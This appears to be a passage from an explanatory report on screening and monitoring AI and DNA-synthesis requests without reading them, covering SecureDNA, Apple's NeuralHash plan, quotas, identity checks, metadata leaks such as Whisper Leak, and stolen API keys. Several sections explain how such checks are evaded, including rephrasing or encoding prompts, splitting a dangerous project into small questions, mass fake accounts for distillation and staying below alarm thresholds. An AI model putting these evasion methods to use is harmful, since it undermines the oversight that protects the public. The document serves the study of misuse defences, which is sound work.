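A token can be quite specific. Influenza strains share many windows, so everyone who works on influenza A needs a basic token for it. A laboratory needs separate permission for the windows found only in the 1918 pandemic strain, which the basic token does not cover.

This combines admission with a judgement about content, much as Wybitul proposed for AI, but the people running the check do not need to read the order. The laboratory gives up some privacy because the database receives its token, which shows what viruses the laboratory may order. Each time an exemption lets through a publicly known hazard, SecureDNA notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers.

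### Speed, cost and false alarms

Matching hashes takes so little computing that SecureDNA can screen a typical order faster than most web pages load.

| Part of the system | Hardware | Letters screened per second |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company's software | One processor core | 1,100 |
| Benchtop machine's software | One core of a $50 Raspberry Pi | More than 100 |
| Key servers | Modest four-core machines | 4,400 |
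| Database | One disk | 41,500 |

The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. Baum and colleagues estimated in 2024 that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years.

They also tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders for genes and shorter pieces, 67 million letters in all. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes. Each denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so they count no false alarms. Some customers might disagree, because more than a third of the denials were for relatives of listed viruses. Almost all of these relatives can make people or animals ill, but a laboratory studying one would still have to ask for an exemption.

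Accidental matches should be extremely rare. The system flagged none of the orders that used DNA to store data, which totalled 6 million letters. An early SecureDNA project page predicted about one accidental false alarm in all of 2030. FAST-NA Scanner's makers advertise a false-positive rate below 2%, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of screening tools.

Real orders show how often the system inconveniences honest customers, but not how often it would stop an attacker. To estimate the latter, Gretton, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening*, used M13, a virus that infects bacteria. They protected nine of its windows, invited a "red team" to get past the screening with up to 21,000 mutated versions of each, and then measured how well the mutants worked. From the results they estimated that a similar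 list for dangerous pathogens would block 99.999% of working attacks. This extrapolates a long way from one bacterial virus, though they also tested the list on orders designed to evade detection.

### Apple's plan to match photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a similar system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos people upload to iCloud. It planned to check these photos against a hidden list without looking at the ones that didn't match or revealing to the phone which ones did.

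Exact matching would fail if someone cropped or compressed a picture, so Apple used NeuralHash, a neural network that is supposed to give the same short code to slightly different copies of one photo. Apple's server blinded the codes of the known images with a secret key, and every phone would store a table of the blinded codes. For each photo, the phone would look up one entry in the table, use it to lock a small package called a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo.

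The arithmetic resembles an OPRF. Suppose Apple's secret key is 7 and, as before, everyone knows that 2 raised to that key is 13. One image on the list has a code that hashes to 3, so the table holds 3⁷, which is 2. A phone with a copy of that image picks two random powers, say 4 and 3, and computes two numbers:

- 3⁴ × 2³, which comes to 4. The phone sends this to Apple.
- 2⁴ × 13³, which comes to 8. The phone locks the voucher with this and does not send it.

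Apple raises 4 to the power 7, gets 8, and can open the voucher. If the phone had a different photo whose code hashed to 9 but led to the same place in the table, it would send 9⁴ × 2³, which is 2. It would still lock the voucher with 8, but Apple would compute 2⁷ = 13 and could not open it. The phone does the same work in both cases, so nothing on it shows whether the photo matched.

Opening a voucher would give Apple a small copy of the photo, still locked with a second key that belonged to the account, and one Shamir share of that key. Apple set the threshold at 30 shares, so it could not read any of the pictures until an account had 30 matches. It could then rebuild the key and look at all the matching pictures, and a reviewer would decide whether to report the account. Phones would also send occasional fake matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold.

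The threshold was a good defence against accidental matches. In Apple's tests, 100 million innocent photos produced three false matches. Apple cautiously assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 innocent photos would expect about 0.1 false matches and would be very unlikely to reach the threshold of 30 by chance. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

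But people could also produce false matches on purpose. Within two weeks, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones, and others soon made unrelated pictures with identical codes. Somebody might have sent such pictures to an enemy to get that person investigated. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that its servers would check every match with a separate, secret hash before a person saw it.

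Critics worried more about the hidden list, because phone owners could not tell what was on it and a government might order Apple to add political images. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, who had built a similar system at Princeton, warned in the *Washington Post* that somebody could easily repurpose the technology for surveillance and censorship. Apple promised to use the same list worldwide and to include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. An auditor could have confirmed where the entries came from, but phone owners would still have had to trust those organisations about what the pictures showed.

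More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. One of its privacy executives later explained that scanning everyone's private photos would give thieves new targets and could lead to demands for searches of other content.

SecureDNA's list is also hidden, so outsiders have to trust its curators. The risk of misuse is smaller because few people order DNA, and SecureDNA tells them which known hazard their order matched. A hidden list of forbidden questions for a chatbot would be closer to Apple's, since it could cover anything from nerve agents to a banned newspaper.

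### Why questions are harder to list

Both systems look for specific items on a list made in advance. Those items are also what the systems are trying to stop, since someone needs a virus's sequence to make it and an abuse image is itself illegal. A question to a language model is only a means to an answer, and it can be worded in many ways. If each word in a twelve-word question has two reasonable substitutes, the question has 531,441 versions, without changing the word order or the language.

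DNA can be reworded too, because several three-letter groups can code for the same amino acid. A typical chain of 20 amino acids can be spelled in billions of ways. SecureDNA translates the DNA into amino acids first, so one entry covers every spelling. Nobody can similarly reduce all versions of an English question to one standard form.

Changing the amino acids themselves is risky for an attacker, because a protein with too many changes usually stops working. The red team in Gretton and colleagues' experiment had to evade the list while keeping the virus viable. Rephrasing a question carries no such risk, because language models understand different phrasings very well.

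A user of a benchtop DNA machine could make a dangerous sequence look harmless by swapping the letters A and C in the order, then swap the bottles of A and C so that the machine still makes the original DNA. SecureDNA can guard against this by checking all 24 ways of rearranging the four letters. But a user can explain any code to a language model at the start of a conversation, and no list could cover every possible code.

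A provider could try something like NeuralHash for meaning, which would give similar questions the same code. The encrypted classifiers described earlier are one attempt to judge meaning, but they make many more mistakes than list matching. At Llama Guard's false-positive rate in Min and colleagues' tests, an innocent person who sent 2,000 prompts would get about 37 false flags, which exceeds Apple's threshold of 30. Raising the threshold would let attackers get more answers before they reached it, and for the worst dual-use questions even one answer may be too many. Apple could wait for 30 matches because it was looking for collections, while SecureDNA can deny an order because of a single window.

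Even a perfect encoding of a request's meaning would not reveal why somebody was asking. SecureDNA has the same problem, but it can use exemption tokens because an order matches a particular virus that a biosafety officer has approved. If only the model's answer is dangerous, there is nothing on the user's side to match.

### AI requests that a list can catch

Some AI requests look like DNA orders. Biological design tools often take a sequence as input and return another, so a provider could cut both into windows and compare them with SecureDNA's list. Asimov already offers a SecureDNA check inside Kernel, its DNA design software. The same approach should work for a tool that returns stored records, as in Kaminow's Opal, or for chemistry software that takes a molecular structure. For molecules, the list would again have to be long, to cover variants made by small changes.

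The virology laboratory could use such a tool with an exemption token. Most of the windows in its sequence would match a virus it has permission to study, so they would pass the check. The database's operator would not see the mutations directly, but it might learn roughly where they were. Changing one letter alters at most 30 of the 30-letter windows, and those would stop matching the original virus while the windows around them still matched. A laboratory that needs to keep the positions of its mutations secret might not accept this leak.

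The check works only if the laboratory gives the tool a sequence. If the laboratory instead asks a general chatbot what happens when the 200th amino acid of a named protein changes from alanine to valine, the prompt contains no 30-letter window to match. The chatbot could still work out the full sequence, so a provider would have to check its working and its answer as well as the prompt.

Screening also relies on an honest party to do the blinding. SecureDNA assumes that DNA companies do not want to make hazards, and Baum and colleagues accept that no software can stop a company that does. A fully encrypted AI service would share the encrypted classifiers' weakness, because a dishonest user could have one sequence checked and send another to the model. A benchtop machine avoids this by screening the sequence it is about to make, provided its owner can't alter the software. An AI provider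 could get a similar result by running the design tool and the window-cutting software together in an enclave.

Better design tools also weaken the list, because they can sometimes find a protein that does the same job as a known one but has a quite different sequence, in effect a paraphrase. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs on sequence fragments from proteins of concern that AI had rewritten. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers other approaches urgent, and Baum and colleagues expect screening to fail eventually, once tools can produce enough new designs for the same harmful function.

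Baum and colleagues suggest keeping the design tools behind the provider's interface and adding any hazardous designs to the screening list. They calculate that the list could grow to 10¹⁴ entries and still cause only about one accidental false alarm a month. That would be enough for a million windows from each of 100,000 designs for each of 1,000 harmful functions. Google DeepMind has tried a related idea, a watermark for AI-generated proteins, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a proof of concept. A DNA company could use such a mark to recognise a sequence from an AI tool, but only if the tool's makers had added it.

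Nobody would have to read the designs to put them on the list. SecureDNA's key servers can hash a new entry without seeing it, just as they hash an order. If a customer's starting sequence matched a listed virus, a design tool in an enclave could automatically add the windows of its new design to the list. The virology laboratory could then order its design with a token, but DNA companies using the list would refuse to make it for anyone who stole the file.

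## What can quotas and logs catch when the content is hidden?

A provider that can't read requests and has no list to check them against can still count them and log when they arrive. It can stop a customer who reaches a quota and search the logs afterwards for unusual behaviour. Anonymous access and private inference rely heavily on quotas and logs, but people who favour storing the content of requests think these tools miss the worst misuse.

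### Projects that need many requests

A quota stops a harmful project only if the project needs more requests than honest customers do. Copying a model by distillation does, because it involves training another model on a great many of the first model's answers. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can use distillation to copy abilities it would otherwise have to develop. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes another 151 million, between May and July 2026, to Alibaba.

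Counting prompts works better than reading them one at a time when someone is collecting a model's answers as training data. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Nobody would refuse one such prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest this kind of collection. A quota limits the total number of prompts even if the provider can't see that they are alike.

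The time a project takes under a quota is

days = requests needed ÷ (number of accounts × daily quota)

With a quota of 200 requests a day, the results differ enormously:

| Project | Requests | One account | 100 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 2,070 years | 21 years | 38 days |
| MiniMax's campaign | 13 million | 178 years | 21 months | 4 days |
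| The attack on Gemini | 100,000 | 16 months | 5 days | Same day |
| A dangerous project split into twenty questions | 20 | Same day | Same day | Same day |

The last row is the difficult one for dual-use capabilities. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a customer had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The draft covered the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses and statistics. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone preserve or transfer that gene's function. Any quota that lets an honest scientist complete a grant application would also have let this customer complete one.

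Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A quota might have slowed that work, but a vaccine developer could easily send as many messages.

Lowering the quota for the most sensitive subjects doesn't solve this. The virology laboratory would use a restricted model every working day, while an impostor might need it for only one afternoon. A limit of five questions a day would therefore hinder the laboratory more than the impostor.

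### Thousands of accounts

Quotas also weaken as one party collects more accounts. Companies that distil Claude usually go through resellers, who open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. An earlier count of Alibaba's exchanges comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators, reported in 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). Dividing the published figures by accounts and days gives a rough estimate of each account's daily use.

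| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba, in the letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its customers' questions | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |

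A quota of 200 a day would have cut Alibaba's peak to about 700,000 exchanges and Zhipu's total to about 550,000. It would hardly have affected the other three. Moonshot had been sending some of its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as its own model's. Six questions a day is light use for one person, so no tolerable quota would have stopped this.

The supply of accounts seems large. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI), adds that the companies spread their requests over several AI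 providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Even a provider that enforces its own quota perfectly may therefore limit only a fraction of the project's requests.

A copier may also need fewer exchanges than these totals. In its own experiments, Anthropic got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

### What a verified identity adds

Verification makes each extra account harder to get. If every account had to belong to a different person, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people or their documents.

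Criminals already have ways to get through identity checks. Anthropic investigated a Russian-speaking group that used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and to answer the identity checks automatically. The group also set up lookalike verification pages that relayed everything to the real service, so that when a victim completed a genuine check, the group could take over the verified session. An AI provider that bought the same kind of checks would probably face the same tricks.

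The person using an account may also not be its owner. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The three US agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Someone with a stolen key uses the account of a customer whom the provider may have properly verified.

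A provider that has correctly identified a customer must still decide whether to serve them. According to 台灣產經新聞網, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google had confirmed selling AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. US export rules allowed the sales, but the two companies still had to decide what to let these known customers do.

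To enforce quotas alone, a provider can verify each person's identity just once. It would check a passport, record that it had issued a credential for that passport this year, and certify an anonymous credential without seeing the secret inside. The holder could then make 200 requests a day that the provider could not connect to the passport. This would make it much harder for one person to collect a thousand quotas.

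The user would have to be careful about timing. A commenter on Crapis and Buterin's proposal notes that people tend to start using a service within minutes of paying a deposit, so an observer can match the two, especially when few others are joining. Waiting a day would help. The commenter also suggests letting users prove that they meet legal requirements without giving up their privacy.

Requiring a deposit for each account can partly replace checking passports, because it makes extra accounts cost money. But at 100 dollars each, 20,000 deposits come to 2 million dollars, which a large AI company could afford. The company would also get back whatever it didn't spend if every account kept to its quota.

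Hiding a user's identity after verification makes investigations much harder. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. If requests were unlinkable, it would see payment details only at registration and could not compare the accounts' behaviour afterwards. Anthropic also asks suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who fail, which it couldn't do if it had no way of finding them again.

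### What a blind request still reveals

A log of hidden requests can contain a lot of metadata. Most of it is useful to a monitor, though most of it can also be hidden, with some drawbacks.

| Metadata | What a provider might infer | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Who is responsible, and how much they use | Anonymous credentials |
| Time | Working hours, time zone, automation | Random delays |
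| Size | A short question or a long document | Rounding up to a few fixed sizes |
| Price | Which model, and how long the answer was | Flat prices |
| Latency | Length, and whether the server had just processed similar text | Holding every answer for a fixed time |
| Errors | Faulty software, or someone testing the limits | Putting the error inside the encrypted answer |

How much of this the provider can still see depends on the method. An OPRF call has a fixed size, so the provider sees little except the account, the time and the number of calls. Under homomorphic encryption, the server performs the same steps whatever the prompt is about, so the running time reveals the prompt's length but not its subject. The server also can't tell when an answer is finished, because the end marker is encrypted. It has to generate a fixed number of tokens, or the user has to tell it when to stop, which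 reveals the answer's length.

An enclave leaks much more. The model runs almost as it would on an ordinary server, at a speed that can depend on the text, and the operator can time it from outside and watch the encrypted answer leave piece by piece. So enclaves, the most practical way to run a large model on hidden requests, also give a metadata monitor the most information.

Blind blocking removes one of the most useful errors, a long run of refusals, because the provider doesn't know that it has refused anything.

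### Linking requests that should be unlinkable

Metadata can also undo anonymity. The engineer who found that a provider could link users through Crapis and Buterin's encrypted refund totals also argued that the server sees a detailed profile of every request, even if the cryptography is perfect. The profile includes:

- the number of tokens in the answer;
- the delay before the first token, which depends on the length of the prompt and on whether the server has kept earlier calculations for the same opening text;
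- the time taken to write the rest;
- the success rate of speculative decoding, a method in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. The guesses succeed more often on some subjects than on others.

The engineer expected a simple clustering algorithm to sort these profiles by user. His evidence comes from related attacks. Researchers have matched traffic entering and leaving Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, with about 96% accuracy. vLLM, which many companies use to run language models, had a flaw before version 0.9.0 that let an outsider tell from response times whether two requests began with the same eight tokens. The test scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. He didn't report a test on an anonymous AI service, so it is unclear how many users his method would re-identify.

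The flat prices he proposed would also make requests look alike. Four maximum lengths for answers, from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and four sizes for prompts would give 16 kinds of request. If 1,600 people used the service in an hour, spread evenly across those kinds, each would be hidden in a group of 100.

Another participant objected that real requests vary too much for this, since the same interface can be asked to translate two words or prove a theorem. His own requests cost about a cent on average, but he needed a budget of more than 5 dollars to cover the largest possible answer. He estimated the overhead without refunds at roughly a hundredfold. He proposed using mixnets (relays that shuffle many people's messages before passing them on) and running a small model on the user's computer to remove identifying details from prompts.

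He also defended imperfect anonymity, because even if a provider links 80% of someone's requests by content and timing, the other 20%, perhaps on a different subject, stay anonymous. This is reassuring for ordinary users but discouraging for misuse monitoring, since someone who knows what gives them away will work to disguise the requests that matter.

### Whisper Leak

The most thorough measurement of what metadata reveals about content is *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), in which two Microsoft researchers tried to recognise the subject of a chatbot conversation from its encrypted internet traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces.

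The researchers chose one subject, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question. They sent each version to a model 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the traffic. Then they trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. They did this for 28 models.

To estimate how well an observer would do, the researchers assumed one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 about something else. For 17 of the 28 models, they calculated that the observer could catch 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those 17, the observer could catch half.

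Results varied widely, even for the same model served by different companies. At the setting that caught half the target conversations, every flag was correct when OpenAI served GPT-4o mini, but only 0.4% were correct when Microsoft served it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, and Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent one at a time, were both hard to spy on.

The perfect scores need some caution because McDonald and Bar Or warn that they extrapolate from a much smaller test. Their figures fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in a set of that size corresponds to 4.3 in every 10,000 conversations. With an average of 0.5 correct detections in the same 10,000, precision (the share of flags that are right) is 10.5%. McDonald and Bar Or report exactly this figure for OpenAI's o1-mini at that setting, so a single question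 may separate it from the models with 100%.

The study recorded no false alarms in 2,340 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 780, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if an observer caught 20% of the target conversations, only about one in 65 flags would be correct. The study shows convincingly that the subject of a conversation leaks, but it doesn't show that an observer could rely on each flag.

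McDonald and Bar Or told the providers about the leak in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to each piece of an answer. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, the random text lowered the classifier's average precision from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time had a similarly small effect on OpenAI's version of the model, though it worked well on most other models. Sending fake pieces also helped, but doubled or tripled the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think that random text probably makes the current attack impractical, but that no single defence removes the leak.

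### The same leak as a monitor

A provider that couldn't read its customers' prompts could try the same method. It would send its own test questions about, say, how viruses escape vaccines, record the sizes and timings of the answers, and look for similar patterns in its customers' traffic.

Suppose the provider's classifier recognises 20% of conversations on the subject and wrongly flags 1 in 2,340 of the others. If the flags are independent, someone who discusses the subject ten times has an 89% chance of being flagged at least once, and so loses most of their privacy. But if only 1 conversation in 100,000 is on the subject, every 100,000 conversations will produce about 43 false flags and an average of 0.2 correct ones, so only about 1 flag in 215 will be correct. Even a correct flag would reveal only the subject, and the virology laboratory would produce the same pattern of flags as someone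 planning to evade its vaccine.

Users with the most to hide can also avoid the leak more easily. They can turn off the piece-by-piece display, ask for answers in an unusual format, or add a long irrelevant task to each question, while most honest users won't know that they need to.

False positives are a bigger problem for a provider than for a spy. A secret police force with a list of 215 names can watch everyone on it by other means, but a company that suspended 215 customers to stop one would soon have few customers left in that field.

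A provider that runs the model in the ordinary way can disguise the traffic from outsiders and still keep accurate records for itself. An enclave is supposed to make the provider an outsider too. If the enclave pads and delays its answers before sending them, it protects the laboratory from both the spy and the provider, but the provider loses most of its ability to monitor use.

### Stolen keys

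Metadata is much better at catching stolen credentials, because a monitor can compare an account's usage with its own history. IBM's *LLMjacking* describes a small startup whose bill rose from 180 dollars a month to 82,000 dollars in two days, nearly 7,000 times its usual daily rate. A monitor could detect that jump without reading any prompts. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports a case in which charges reached almost 1 million dollars before the victim stopped them. Thieves can pass a key to a reseller within minutes, so waiting for the monthly bill is far too slow.

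The timing of requests can reveal smaller thefts. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), an honest company's key gets little use at night and on weekends, while a resold key is used heavily all week. In one case it describes, each request looked normal and only the weekly pattern revealed the theft.

Amazon's cloud service already sells a monitor of this kind. It works from logs of activity on the customer's account, as AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* explains, and learns which models each user normally calls and how. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes an alert for unusual token counts that coincide with other odd signals. AWS gives its general alert for unusual model use a default severity of "Low", which seems right for evidence that often has an innocent explanation. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, a volume-based detection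 rule, warns that some legitimate workloads will exceed any fixed threshold.

A careful thief with a stolen key can avoid detection by staying below the monitor's alarm threshold. Suppose a bank averages 10,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 1,500, and its monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 14,500. A thief could add 4,000 requests on a typical day without triggering the alarm. With keys from ten such banks, the thief could make 40,000 requests a day.

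Anthropic found a French-speaking hacker doing something close to this. The hacker's software collected exposed keys and rotated among them so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. A campaign against European political parties and media ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In another case, criminals used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic argues that thefts from businesses are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. That is a good reason to keep metadata, but it doesn't by itself show that monitoring requires reading the text.

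### One flag in a thousand

Finding rare misusers is harder than finding stolen keys because even an accurate monitor will flag far more innocent customers than misusers, a problem that better software can only partly overcome. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, is planning serious misuse. If its metadata monitor flags 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 misusers and about 100,000 other customers, so only about 1 in 1,000 flagged customers will be a misuser. These error rates are optimistic, since Llama Guard did much worse in Min and colleagues' tests even though it could process the text.

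The monitor would flag 99 misusers and 99,999 honest customers, so about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 honest customers.

A provider that can read the text can review this many flags. At five minutes each, 100,000 flags would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Without the text, the reviewers would have only each account's odd timings to judge by.

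Repeated flags help if their errors are independent. A second flag from an equally good test would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, and a third to about 91%. But metadata errors tend to repeat. A laboratory that runs its software at night for innocent reasons will look odd every month.

In Anthropic's bird flu case, such a log would have recorded that the researcher connected through rented servers in the US and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated name. Those details suggest that someone is hiding, which is useful for enforcing a ban on certain countries, but they don't suggest that the person is working on bird flu. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Metadata could have helped Anthropic find these efforts, but it needed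 to know their subject matter to identify the worrying ones.

### A flag nobody can open

A provider's options after a flag depend on who is likely to be at fault. If the likely culprit is someone using a stolen key, the provider can ask the key's owner. If 1 key in 1,000 were stolen, the same monitor would be right about one flag in 11, and the owner could settle most cases by checking whether its own staff had sent the flagged requests, such as 4,000 on a Sunday night. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards goes further by sending the flag to the customer's staff, who can read the text.

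If the provider suspects the account's owner of misuse, it has only blunt options, which are to lower the quota, withdraw the restricted model or ask for proof of identity. An identity check is probably the fairest because most honest customers can pass it, but a qualified scientist with bad intentions can pass it too. Suspending every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 honest customers for each misuser.

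The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. This makes some sense against a network of thousands of coordinated accounts. Against individuals, where only 1 flag in 1,000 is correct, it would mean secretly giving worse answers to vaccine researchers, who might not find out until an experiment failed.

The provider could also ask a flagged customer to reveal some hidden requests. If it had kept hashes, as in the tamper check described earlier, it could confirm that the revealed text matched the original requests. The laboratory might refuse because its mutations are still unpublished. If every misuser and a tenth of honest customers refused, a refusal would raise the chance of misuse from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. But a misuser who had split a project into twenty questions that each looked like coursework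 could agree to show one.
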